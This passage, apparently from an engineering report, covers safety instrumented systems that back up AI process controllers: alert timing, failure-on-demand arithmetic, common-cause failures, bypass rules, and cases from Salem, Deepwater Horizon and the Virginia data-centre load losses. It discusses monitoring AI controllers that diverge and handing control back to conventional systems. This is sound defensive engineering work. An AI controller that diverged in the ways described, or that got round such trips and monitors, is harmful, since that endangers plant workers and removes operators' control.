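| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms |

Data centres have batteries that typically supply the servers during a voltage dip and return them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But owners told NERC that some data centres also count the dips. Typically, after three dips in one minute, the data centre switches to its backup supply and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

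The dip counter is a sensible rule for one building, since repeated dips may come before a longer power cut. The problem was that many buildings had similar counters and measured the same dips. Given the timing of the dips that evening, the counters would not have acted with a limit of five dips a minute or a window of 15 seconds. Different settings in different buildings would also have spread out the loss.

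Losing that much demand made the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, compared with a normal 60, and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports it. Neither rise endangered the grid, but NERC warned that operators had long planned for suddenly losing large power stations, not for losing so much demand.

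It happened again on a larger scale. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and many neighbouring states, about 1,500 MW of load left the grid in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure disconnected a line and 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. The voltage then rose so high that another 1,099 MW left. Together, these two figures slightly exceed PJM's total. PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and it is allowed 30.

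The second wave is more worrying for anyone designing a facility alert, because the data centres that disconnected first created the condition that made the others disconnect. A shutdown that is safe for each machine can therefore spread through a shared utility, even after the original fault has gone.

### What NERC has advised and required since

In its review, NERC advised grid companies to obtain models of how large loads respond to disturbances, study how much load a fault could remove, and consider those losses when setting up automatic reconnection. It also advised them to agree on how fast large loads may return.

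NERC followed this with a formal alert in September 2025. The replies showed that, of about 33,000 MW of operating data-centre load NERC evaluated, the grid companies' models could not predict how 77 percent would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It lists seven "essential actions", including better models, fault recorders, and tests of new data centres at voltages 10 percent above and below normal. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report what they were doing by 3 August, but the actions themselves are not compulsory, and NERC can't penalise companies for doing nothing. The action on preventing load losses excludes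 reductions that customers' own equipment initiates, which is what happened in Virginia. For those, NERC only asks grid companies to work with customers where possible. A separate voluntary guideline from the same month, described in NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), is aimed directly at data-centre companies and equipment makers.

Regulators are preparing binding rules. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads, and rules for registering their owners, by 31 December. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover grid connection, operating data and communications, and the coordination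 of protection equipment. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the drafts would apply to loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above, and that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

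None of this yet requires a data centre to stay connected during a brief fault. The grid operator PJM expects NERC to include such "ride-through" requirements in standards in 2027. PJM already filed its own in November, citing the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes an earlier version of PJM's proposal, under which a data centre could reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip but would have to return to more than 90 percent of its previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The local grid company, Dominion, already requires large electronic loads to ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the 2024 sequence. In Texas, the equivalent rule exempts data centres already operating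 by 14 November 2025, among others, so old settings may remain in use there for years.

PJM's proposal also shows how a rule for the grid can conflict with a building's safe state. It would let cooling equipment trip if the voltage fell below 35 percent of normal, while the servers would still have to return within two seconds. An operator would need to restart the cooling quickly or store enough chilled water to cool the servers until it restarted.

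### How far this applies to AI divergence

The platform, fire, earthquake and grid systems all respond to physical events. A second gas detector can confirm a leak, and several seismic stations can confirm an earthquake. None of these systems is triggered by an AI's behaviour. Google's data-centre cooling comes closer, because it leaves AI control automatically when the AI breaks a safety constraint, but this changes how one plant runs its cooling and does not alert other equipment.

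An AI's bad command may have no physical effect yet, so if the reactor waited for its temperature sensor to confirm the alert, it would lose the monitor's early warning. For an AI alert, the local check should test only whether the ordered action is safe at that moment. For example, a robot holding a heavy part over a walkway should put it down before it stops.

The rate of false alerts is also harder to estimate for AI failures than for earthquakes. Seismologists can compare thousands of earthquakes with the alerts they produced. A site with a new AI model may have no confirmed failures to compare with its alarms, so its value for p in the earlier formula is little more than a guess. This favours responses that do little harm when the alert is wrong. Switching all ten reactors to conventional control usually reduces efficiency somewhat, whereas tripping all ten might empty a shared water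 tank or overload a backup supply.

A timed return to normal operation suits an earthquake alert, which is over within minutes, but not an alert about a faulty model, because the model stays faulty until someone replaces it.

The Virginia events apply to AI alerts more directly, because the danger came from the response. If a data centre drawing 1,000 MW shut down every server on one AI alert, the grid would lose two-thirds as much demand as it did in July 2024. The data centre could instead shut down a tenth of its servers each minute, which would give the grid operator ten minutes to adjust. If the alert concerns the cooling and the cooling stops, the halls may overheat long before the ten minutes are up. The cooling therefore has to keep running under conventional control while the servers shut down in stages, so the matrix needs separate columns for cooling and servers.

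## Whether the chain is fast and reliable enough

An alert can trigger the right action and still fail because the valves move too late or one of them has seized. Engineers check for these two problems separately. They add up the delays and compare the total with the process safety time, and they estimate the probability that some part will be out of order when an alert arrives.

### Process safety time and the half rule

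IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, measures process safety time from the moment of failure. In the reactor, that is when the coolant stops, and the vessel reaches 120 °C after 600 seconds. A common rule of thumb gives the safety system at most half of this time, or 300 seconds.

The rule seems to be a custom, since the standard requires only that the system bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and treats it as a judgement about how much margin is prudent. (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is a single trip, such as the one for high temperature.) Ed Marszal, who sits on the standard's committee, said on the Kenexis podcast in January 2025 that some engineers borrow the factor of two from the Nyquist sampling theorem,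 a result about how often to measure a signal. He thinks they don't need the factor of two as long as the trip takes less than the time available.

Engineers also disagree about when to start counting. Dearden counts from the moment the process reaches the trip point. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, splits the process safety time into the time before the trip point and the time after it, and only the second part is available to the safety system. The reactor reaches its fixed trip point of 100 °C 300 seconds after the failure. If the trip then needs 135 seconds to take effect, it finishes 435 seconds after the failure. That is 73 percent of the full 600 seconds, which breaks the half rule, but the 135 seconds are only 45 percent of the 300 seconds left after the trip point, which satisfies it.

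Marszal's committee plans to reduce the confusion by introducing the term "maximum equipment response time" for the time that remains once the sensor has reached the trip point. The set of standards that IEC (2026) began selling in February still contained the 2016 edition, with the old wording.

Dearden would replace the half rule with an estimate of ageing. Valves get stickier and sensors get dirtier, so a trip that is fast enough when new may be too slow ten years later. If a part's response time grows by G percent a year and M years pass before an overhaul, its response time goes from T to

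T·e^(G·M/100)

A margin of half is enough if the delay grows by 7 percent a year for ten years. Dearden suggests yearly growth of 0.5 percent for electronics, 2 percent for valves that handle clean fluids, and 7 percent as a starting guess where deposits or corrosion may slow a part. He offers these figures "for want of anything better" and wants plants to use their own measurements instead. After 20 years at 7 percent, a valve takes about four times as long to move, so a margin of half would be too small for a trip whose delay is mostly valve travel.

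### The reactor's time budget

Suppose again that the AI controller shuts off the coolant. The budget starts with the delay of the cumulative-sum test.

| Stage | Duration | Time since coolant stopped | Temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 105 s | 105 s | 87 °C |
| Logic and channel | 3 s | 108 s | 87.2 °C |
| Valves | 12 s | 120 s | 88 °C |
| Process lag | 120 s | 240 s | 96 °C |

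The process lag is the time between opening the coolant valve and cooling the contents. It includes a minute for full flow to arrive and, more cautiously than in the earlier examples, another minute for the cold water to start drawing heat through the vessel wall. The total for the chain is 240 seconds, or 40 percent of the process safety time, and the temperature peaks near 96 °C.

Faster electronics would hardly help. Marszal estimates that a typical modern sensor responds in 100 to 300 milliseconds and a typical safety controller in about the same time, while a valve closes at roughly an inch per second, so a 12-inch valve needs about 12 seconds. Saving one second anywhere in the chain lowers the peak temperature by less than 0.1 °C. Halving the process lag, perhaps by moving the coolant valve closer to the vessel, lowers it by 4 °C. Marszal also advises engineers to specify a time for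 each part, because a valve supplier can't use a total for the whole trip.

Temperature sensors add a delay that is easy to forget. They usually sit in a thermowell, a metal sheath that protects them from the process, and the sheath has to warm up before the sensor does. If that takes 30 seconds, the peak temperature rises to 98 °C.

The assumption of a steady 4 °C a minute matters far more. Suppose the heating rate doubles with every 10 °C, a common rule of thumb for chemical reactions. The vessel then reaches 120 °C in 203 seconds. The cumulative test would raise its alarm sooner, after 75 seconds, but the rest of the chain takes 135 seconds, so the trip would come at 210 seconds, which is too late. Such a reactor would need a faster remedy, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction.

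For this reason, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use simple arithmetic only for a first estimate:

time available = (harmful value − trip value) ÷ rate of change

They then simulate each failure to include effects that the straight line leaves out. In their example, the distillation section of a para-xylene plant, they compare the results with an industry guideline that operators should have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They present three scenarios, all of which leave operators much less time, so they do not count the alarm as a layer of protection. The reactor's operators have ten minutes at best, so the same guideline would rule out counting on their response too.

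### A robot arm's budget

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 2 metres a second towards a person half a metre away, and its brakes can slow it by 10 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v·t + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the deceleration. Braking alone takes 20 cm. The other 30 cm give the whole chain 150 milliseconds to detect the bad command and apply the brakes.

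A check inside the robot's cabinet might take 4 milliseconds to examine the command, 10 to run the logic and 20 to release a relay. The arm stops after about 27 cm. A site-wide system might read the arm's position every 100 milliseconds, take 50 to process it in the site's safety controller, and take another 50 to send the order back and release the relay. In the worst case, braking starts after 200 milliseconds, and the arm hits the person at about 1.4 metres a second. The check that protects this person therefore has to be local, though the site-wide alert can still stop the neighbouring robots.

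### The probability of failure on demand

A safety trip may sit idle for years, and a fault can go unnoticed all that time. The trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that it won't work when needed. The standards use average PFD to sort safety functions that act no more than about once a year into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Average PFD | Demands missed |
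|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A low PFD isn't enough to claim a level. The standards also set requirements for spare hardware and for how engineers develop and check the system.

The reactor's trip at 100 °C uses one sensor, one safety controller and one set of valves. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which are faults that would block the trip and stay hidden until someone tests it. An illustrative value for λ is 2 per million hours, made up of 0.4 for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic and channel, and 1.5 for the valves.

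If the trip worked at its last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt). For small values this is very close to λt. It climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the time between tests. The average is half the final value:

PFD = (1/T) ∫ λt dt = λT/2

With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours, and the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088, which puts the trip just within SIL 2. With a test every two years, the PFD doubles and the trip drops to SIL 1.

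Engineers calculate how often harm occurs by multiplying the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by how often the process needs the trip. If the reactor loses its cooling once every ten years, a single-channel trip would let it reach 120 °C about once every 1,100 years.

### Two channels and common-cause failure

A second channel, with its own sensor, logic and valves, should make failure much less likely. If the two channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed at time t would be (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 between tests. For the reactor, that average is 0.0001, about 86 times lower than with one channel.

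Some causes disable both channels at once, though. Engineers usually describe such common-cause failures with a single number, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that also take out the other channel. The formula then has two parts:

PFD = ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 10 percent, the first part is 0.00008 and the second is 0.00088, for a total of about 0.00096. Common causes account for roughly nine-tenths of that total, and they reduce the improvement over one channel from 86-fold to ninefold.

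In this model, a third channel that could trip the reactor alone would lower the figure only to 0.00088, because it does not reduce the second part. Halving β to 5 percent would lower it to 0.00053 without any extra channel. The result therefore depends heavily on β, and 10 percent is an assumption here. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) provide a better basis for choosing β in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, with values based on operating experience and a checklist for each type of equipment.

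Guidance on IEC 61511 from IEC (2003), in an edition since replaced, warned that common causes may dominate at SIL 3 and above. It lists blocked instrument connections, corrosion, software errors, power supplies and human errors among them. Each has an equivalent in the reactor:

- If both channels share one temperature sensor, its whole failure rate counts against both. The PFD rises from 0.00096 to about 0.0025.
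- In a power cut, both channels need the backup supply that runs the coolant pump and stirrer. If it fails to start one time in 200, the PFD for power cuts rises to about 0.006.
- If both run the same program and it contains a wrong limit, both will miss the same hazard every time. For that mistake β is 1, and the second channel adds nothing.

The AI and the trip share a coolant valve, which the AI uses for control and the trip uses for safety. If the valve jams shut, the reactor overheats and the trip can't stop it. The IEC's guidance advises against sharing a valve this way. The reactor should have a second coolant valve, in parallel with the first, that only the trip opens.

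Using different equipment in each channel lowers β, but according to the IEC guidance, identical equipment makes maintenance errors less likely, particularly if the alternative is a device that the plant's staff have never used. A plant with a small maintenance crew might do better with two identical sensors in different places than with two types of sensor if nobody knows how to calibrate one of them.

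### How many channels have to agree

With two or more channels, designers also choose how many must signal a trip to shut down the reactor. In one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the reactor alone. Two-out-of-two voting requires both channels, and two-out-of-three requires any two.

The table uses the same λ and β as before. It also assumes that each channel sends a false trip signal once in ten years, that a tenth of these false signals affect all channels together, and that staff repair a faulty channel within three days.

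| Voting | PFD | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00096 | One in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.017 | One in 100 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0011 | One in 100 years |

Two-out-of-two nearly eliminates spurious trips but misses almost twice as many real hazards as a single channel, because one dead channel blocks the trip. It suits equipment for which a needless trip is itself dangerous, such as the carbon dioxide extinguisher. One-out-of-two misses fewer real hazards than a single channel but causes more spurious trips. Two-out-of-three needs a third set of equipment but comes close to the better figure for both spurious trips and missed hazards, so it is a common choice for sensors.

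One-out-of-two is calculated to fall in SIL 3 and two-out-of-three in SIL 2, but this difference is not a sound basis for choosing between them, because a β of 8 percent instead of 10 would put both in SIL 3.

Three sets of valves would be expensive, so plants often use voting for the sensors and duplicate the valves. The reactor would have two feed valves in series, so that closing either one stops the feed, and two coolant valves in parallel, so that opening either one lets the water through.

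### The Salem breakers

A one-out-of-two arrangement at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days. The power that held up Unit 1's control rods ran through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would have dropped the rods and stopped the reactor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75*, the protection system sent a trip signal on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February, but neither breaker opened either time. Operators tripped the reactor by hand on both days.

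The reactor was running at low power, so there was no damage. But *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes the incident as the first time a US commercial nuclear plant had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. ("Scram" means an emergency shutdown.) According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough*, workers did not realise after the first failure that the automatic shutdown had failed, and they restarted the reactor. The second time, operators shut it down about 30 seconds after the automatic system should have.

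The NRC blamed excessive wear in the relays, which open the breakers when the relays lose voltage, and traced the wear to improper maintenance. Each breaker also had a second device, a shunt trip, which opens the breaker when it receives power. NRC staff found that the automatic signal operated only the relays. The plant had worked on these breakers in January, after a similar breaker failed at Unit 2, but the work orders described the job as unrelated to safety, so it got no quality review. The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in 1977 and 1979.

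The formula's β is an average over all causes of failure. A pair of breakers with a β of 10 percent should rarely fail together, but for wear from the same bad maintenance, β was close to 1. Before Salem, the industry had given the NRC various estimates of how likely a reactor was to fail to trip, and the agency's staff had recognised "substantial uncertainties" in them.

The NRC ordered plants with Westinghouse reactors, like Salem's, or Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. It also told all plants to test their different trip devices independently. Those changes gave each breaker two ways to open, one triggered by losing power and the other by receiving it.

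The NRC adopted a wider rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984. Lochbaum (2018) recounts in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* that the regulator and the industry exchanged studies throughout the 1970s without settling the matter, and that the NRC adopted a rule only after a failure in June 1980 and the two at Salem. For pressurised-water reactors like Salem's, the rule requires separate equipment, of a different design from the trip system, that starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine if the reactor fails to trip. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors of this type also need a second, different system to shut the reactor down. Westinghouse reactors do not, even though Salem's were made by Westinghouse. The equipment must differ only from the sensor's output onward, so the two systems may share sensors.

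The task force that had proposed a second shutdown system for Westinghouse plants had blamed poor maintenance and poor management. An NRC meeting record shows that W. Kerr asked it how extra equipment would fix those problems. A system with a different design would not contain the same worn relay, but the same crew would maintain both systems, and if it neglected one it might well neglect the other.

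### Proof tests, partial valve tests and fault injection

Proof tests are used to find the hidden failures counted in λ. In a full test of the reactor's trip, staff heat the sensor or simulate its signal, then check that the feed valve closes completely, the coolant valve opens and the stirrer keeps running. They also time each step, because a valve that takes 40 seconds to move instead of 12 may pass a test that only checks whether it moved.

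The formula λT/2 assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose it finds 90 percent, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The PFD of a single channel is then

0.9 × λT/2 + 0.1 × λ(10T)/2

which comes to about 0.017, nearly double the original figure. A test with a simulated signal would miss a thermowell coated with deposits, for example, because it never heats the thermowell.

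Designers need to know the test interval before they choose the equipment. If the reactor stops for maintenance only every three years, a single channel has a PFD of 0.026, and even two channels together have one of 0.0034. IEC's guidance says that a three-year interval may require more redundancy than a yearly one.

A partial valve test helps when a full test would stop production. The safety controller moves the valve by perhaps 10 or 20 percent of its travel and back while the plant runs. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it will close completely or seal tightly. If a monthly partial test finds 60 percent of valve failures, the valves' share of the PFD falls from 0.0066 to 0.0030, and the whole channel's PFD falls from 0.0088 to about 0.0051, with no new equipment. A valve that overshoots during the test can cause a spurious trip.

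Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the chain responds. For the reactor, an engineer could fill the vessel with water instead of chemicals and replace the independent temperature sensor with a signal generator. The generator's signal starts at 10.4 milliamps (80 °C) and rises by 0.32 milliamps a minute to imitate a complete loss of cooling. The alarm should come after 105 seconds, and the valves should receive their order by 108 seconds and finish moving by 120. The engineer can then repeat the test with the alert cable unplugged, the monitor's program frozen, or the AI sending a stream of "close" commands.

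These tests can find mistakes that failure rates don't include, such as a swapped pair of wires or a limit entered in the wrong units, but they provide little evidence of how often the chain fails. If n tests all succeed, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. Demonstrating a PFD of 0.0088 this way would take about 340 successful tests in a row, and demonstrating 0.00096 would take more than 3,000.

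### What the failure rates leave out

All these calculations describe hardware that fails at random. Engineers estimate λ for a valve by counting failures among many similar valves, and the figure is useful because next year's valves will probably behave much like last year's.

A learned controller's error rate, by contrast, depends on the inputs it receives, so a new supplier's feed could take the rate from zero to once a batch overnight. A model update can also change the rate.

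There is no accepted failure rate for such mistakes. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, finds "no generally agreed norms" for good safety practice with AI. Standards are moving slowly, and the 61508 Association doesn't expect the third edition of IEC 61508 until early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the software company Gofore (2025), that edition will make some provision for algorithms whose behaviour isn't fully predictable, but the subject is still far from mature.

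Operating experience puts only a weak upper limit on the failure rate. The AI at Yokkaichi ran for more than four years without a reported model failure. Under the 3/n rule, applied to years instead of tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75 a year. This limit assumes that the model and the plant stay the same.

Detectors have the same problem. SCADMAN detected all 36 attacks in its test, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 8 percent on similar attacks. That result can't be used to estimate the miss rate for a kind of divergence that wasn't in the data. The delivery-robot trials did count failures on real equipment, but the count depended so heavily on how far ahead the logic looked that it can't be applied to a chemical plant.

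Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, agree that testing alone can't establish that an AI is safe, but argue that it often doesn't have to. If an independent safety function protects the equipment, the AI's mistakes cause needless trips and lost production, so they are a reliability problem. They propose adding a Simplex-style handover to the old controller and say that safety will then be the same as before.

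That argument is largely right for the reactor, but it depends on how often the AI makes the trip necessary. If the AI raised the number of dangerous losses of cooling from one every ten years to one a year, the same single-channel trip would let the vessel reach 120 °C about once in 114 years instead of once in 1,100. Adding a second channel would reduce that to about once in 1,000 years. The monitor should reduce how often the trip is needed, but nobody knows by how much.

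The cautious approach is to assume in the calculation that the monitor provides no protection, and to require the fixed trip at 100 °C to be adequate alone. In the example, the trip is fast enough because it takes full effect after 435 seconds, when the vessel is at 109 °C.

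## False alerts, bypasses and restart

The fixed trip at 100 °C protects the reactor even if the monitor fails, so the monitor's main drawback is its false alerts. Each one can interrupt production, and repeated false alerts can lead people to switch the protection off.

### How often an alert is real

The reactor's monitor makes a check every 15 seconds, or about 2.1 million checks a year. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises about two false alerts a year. Suppose the AI controller really diverges once every ten years and the monitor always detects it. The fraction of alerts that are real is then

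0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 2.1) = 1/22

Operators would see 21 false alerts for each real one, even though the monitor is wrong only once in a million checks. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way. The chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about one in 21 million checks for half the alerts to be real. A plant could not confirm that rate quickly, because even a year without a false alert is consistent with an actual rate of up to three false alerts a year.

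The rate of real divergence is also a guess. If a newly installed model diverges once a year instead of once every ten years, about one alert in three is real. Operators should therefore take alerts more seriously in the weeks after a model update.

Requiring a second measurement to confirm an alarm can remove most false alerts. Suppose the monitor also needs a low reading from an independent flow meter on the coolant line, and the meter gives a false low reading in one of every 1,000 confirmation periods. If the two errors are independent, false alerts fall to about one in 480 years. But if 5 percent of the temperature alarms come from a shared cause that also disturbs the flow meter, such as a dip in the mains voltage, about one false alert still occurs every ten years. Roughly half the alerts would then be real, compared with one in 22 without confirmation.

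Waiting two more samples for the flow reading adds 30 seconds, so the whole chain takes 270 seconds instead of 240 and the peak temperature rises from 96 °C to 98 °C. The reactor can tolerate this delay, but it could not if the reaction's heating rate doubled every 10 °C. The flow meter would also fail to confirm some real problems, such as deposits that block heat but not water. The trip at 100 °C should therefore never wait for confirmation.

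### What a spurious trip costs

*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the plant recovers as consequences of spurious trips. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that fail-safe design makes these trips more likely. According to The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function.

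At $50,000 each, two needless trips of the reactor a year cost $100,000. The equipment suffers too. When a steel part can't shrink as it cools, the stress in it is roughly

E·α·ΔT

where E is the stiffness of the steel, α is how much it expands per degree, and ΔT is the change in temperature. For ordinary steel, this comes to about 2.4 megapascals per degree. If cold water cools a fully restrained part from 80 °C to 20 °C, the stress reaches 144 megapascals, more than half of what would permanently stretch many common steels. One such shock probably does no harm, but repeated ones can crack a weld.

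The most serious drawback of a false alert is the danger of starting up again. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Safety Digest* cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. That estimate goes back to a 1992 survey of large property losses, and it isn't clear whether "five times" compares total numbers or hourly rates. The digest also cites a 2010 study in which half of refinery incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

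Start-up accounts for a smaller share of the board's own cases. The CSB (2005) had investigated 38 significant incidents since 1998, and three of them (8 percent) happened while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. If plants spend 1 percent of their time starting up, an hour of start-up would still be more than eight times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. This estimate is rough because the board chooses which accidents to investigate.

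According to *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, restarts can go wrong because instructions may be inexact, operators rarely practise the steps, valves may be in the wrong position, and people may be tired and under pressure to resume production. In July 2024, a Texas plant was restarting a fired heater four days after Hurricane Beryl had cut its power and water. *Human Factors Caused a Furnace Tube Rupture* (2025) reports that two misaligned valves reduced the flow through the heater, and the resulting benzene fire caused $9.8 million in damage. A heater tube also ruptured during a start-up in Martinez, California, in November 2023. Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues Latest Reports Highlighting Safety Issues* reports that the fire severely burned one worker and caused about $350 million in damage.

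A monitor that trips the reactor could add more danger than it removes. With a single-channel trip, the vessel reaches 120 °C about once in 1,100 years. If one start-up in 2,400 ends in an equally serious accident, two needless restarts a year add about the same risk. This is a good reason for most alerts to switch the reactor to conventional control, which needs no restart.

### Deepwater Horizon

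On 20 April 2010, gas from a blowout exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later testified that the crew had "inhibited" the rig's general alarm. The control panel would still show a problem, but no alarm would sound throughout the rig. Williams said he was told that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010).

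The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that the detectors worked and that the bridge crew monitored them and could sound the general alarm. It added that repeated false alarms increase risk. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* quotes part of an April inspection report, released by the company, that found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the shipping news site gCaptain, defends inhibiting detectors where steam or welding smoke would set them off.

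Transocean's concern was reasonable, because people are less likely to believe an alarm after shower steam has set one off and woken the whole crew. But with the general alarm inhibited, everyone relied on someone on the bridge to warn them.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a more troubling bypass on the control panel for the blowout preventer, a set of valves meant to seal the well. Raised air pressure kept flammable gas out of the panel, and an automatic system cut the panel's power if the pressure fell. Opening the panel's doors also lowered the pressure, so the crew bypassed the system to avoid needless shutdowns. A crew member reportedly told a technician that the system had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet did the same. Investigators could not establish exactly what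 ignited the gas, so the bypass may not have affected the outcome.

### Rules for a bypass

Plants can't avoid bypasses altogether. A technician who recalibrates the reactor's independent temperature sensor has to disconnect it, which would otherwise trip the reactor. The usual rules cover four things:

- Someone without responsibility for production authorises the bypass in writing, for one named device.
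- The bypass expires after a set time, such as two hours, and operators get a warning beforehand.
- Operators' screens show the bypass until it ends, and each shift tells the next about it.
- Another measure covers the hazard in the meantime. For the reactor, conventional control replaces the AI while an operator watches a second thermometer beside a trip button.

Operators need a clear display of active faults and overrides. In September 2009, an audit of Deepwater Horizon found a panel with so many of both that its fire and gas detection didn't work. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about the problem.

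The time limit matters because a bypassed trip fails on every demand. Bypassing a single-channel trip for about 11 hours a year, without other protection against the hazard, raises its probability of failure on demand from 0.0088 to 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2. If someone forgets a bypass over a 60-hour weekend, the probability rises to nearly 0.016.

The CSB advises plants never to bypass critical safety devices for troubleshooting during start-ups and shutdowns. Staff may be especially tempted to do so then, because unusual conditions can set off alarms designed for normal running. If staff keep asking to bypass the same alarm, engineers should repair it or reconsider its threshold, because stricter paperwork for bypasses won't make the alarm more accurate.

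### Automatic trips and operators' decisions

Deepwater Horizon also shows the risk of waiting for a person to act. Its gas detectors did not stop the engines automatically. When several gas alarms reached the bridge, the officer on watch had the shutdown controls but no training or procedure on when to use them, and nobody shut the engines down. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

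But the engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well. Without the thrusters, the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well, so shutting down the engines automatically on every gas alarm would also have been dangerous. It was defensible to leave the decision to a person, but that person should have had a rule to follow.

Too many alarms make it harder to decide quickly. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators received 275 alarms. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guideline on alarm systems, suggests no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

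No single response time suits every alarm. The reactor's operator has 195 seconds between the cumulative-sum alarm and the fixed trip at 100 °C. The guideline that Akintoye and Harrow used allows far more time for a safety alarm. Engineers commonly assume that an operator fails to respond correctly at least one time in ten. If the reactor relied on an operator instead of the trip, the vessel would reach 120 °C about once a century rather than once in 1,100 years.

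An operator may know that a technician has just disturbed a sensor, so asking one before shutting down the equipment could prevent many needless trips. But an operator who has seen 21 false alerts may dismiss the 22nd even if it is real. Whether to ask first depends on how quickly harm develops and how dangerous the shutdown is.

| Situation | Time available | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moving towards a person | A fraction of a second | Automatic stop |
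| Reactor losing its cooling | Minutes | Automatic trip, which an operator can trigger earlier but not block |
| Gas near the engines of a floating rig | Possibly minutes | Automatic closure of air intakes where the engines can spare them; a trained officer decides on the engines under a written rule |
| Deposits building up in the reactor's cooling system | Weeks | Alert to an operator |

A countdown can help when a needless trip is expensive but the hazard leaves some time to respond. The alert starts a timer, and the equipment trips when the timer runs out unless an operator cancels. If the operator is away or overloaded, the result is a needless trip instead of an accident. The operator should be able to cancel only once, and only while the independent measurements remain within safe limits.

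### A learned agent that resets equipment

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm tried giving a similar decision to a learned agent. They trained it to respond to an intruder in an emulated plant, where software stood in for three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The intruder starts in the office network, breaks into a supervisory computer, learns how it controls the PLCs, and then tampers with a tank.

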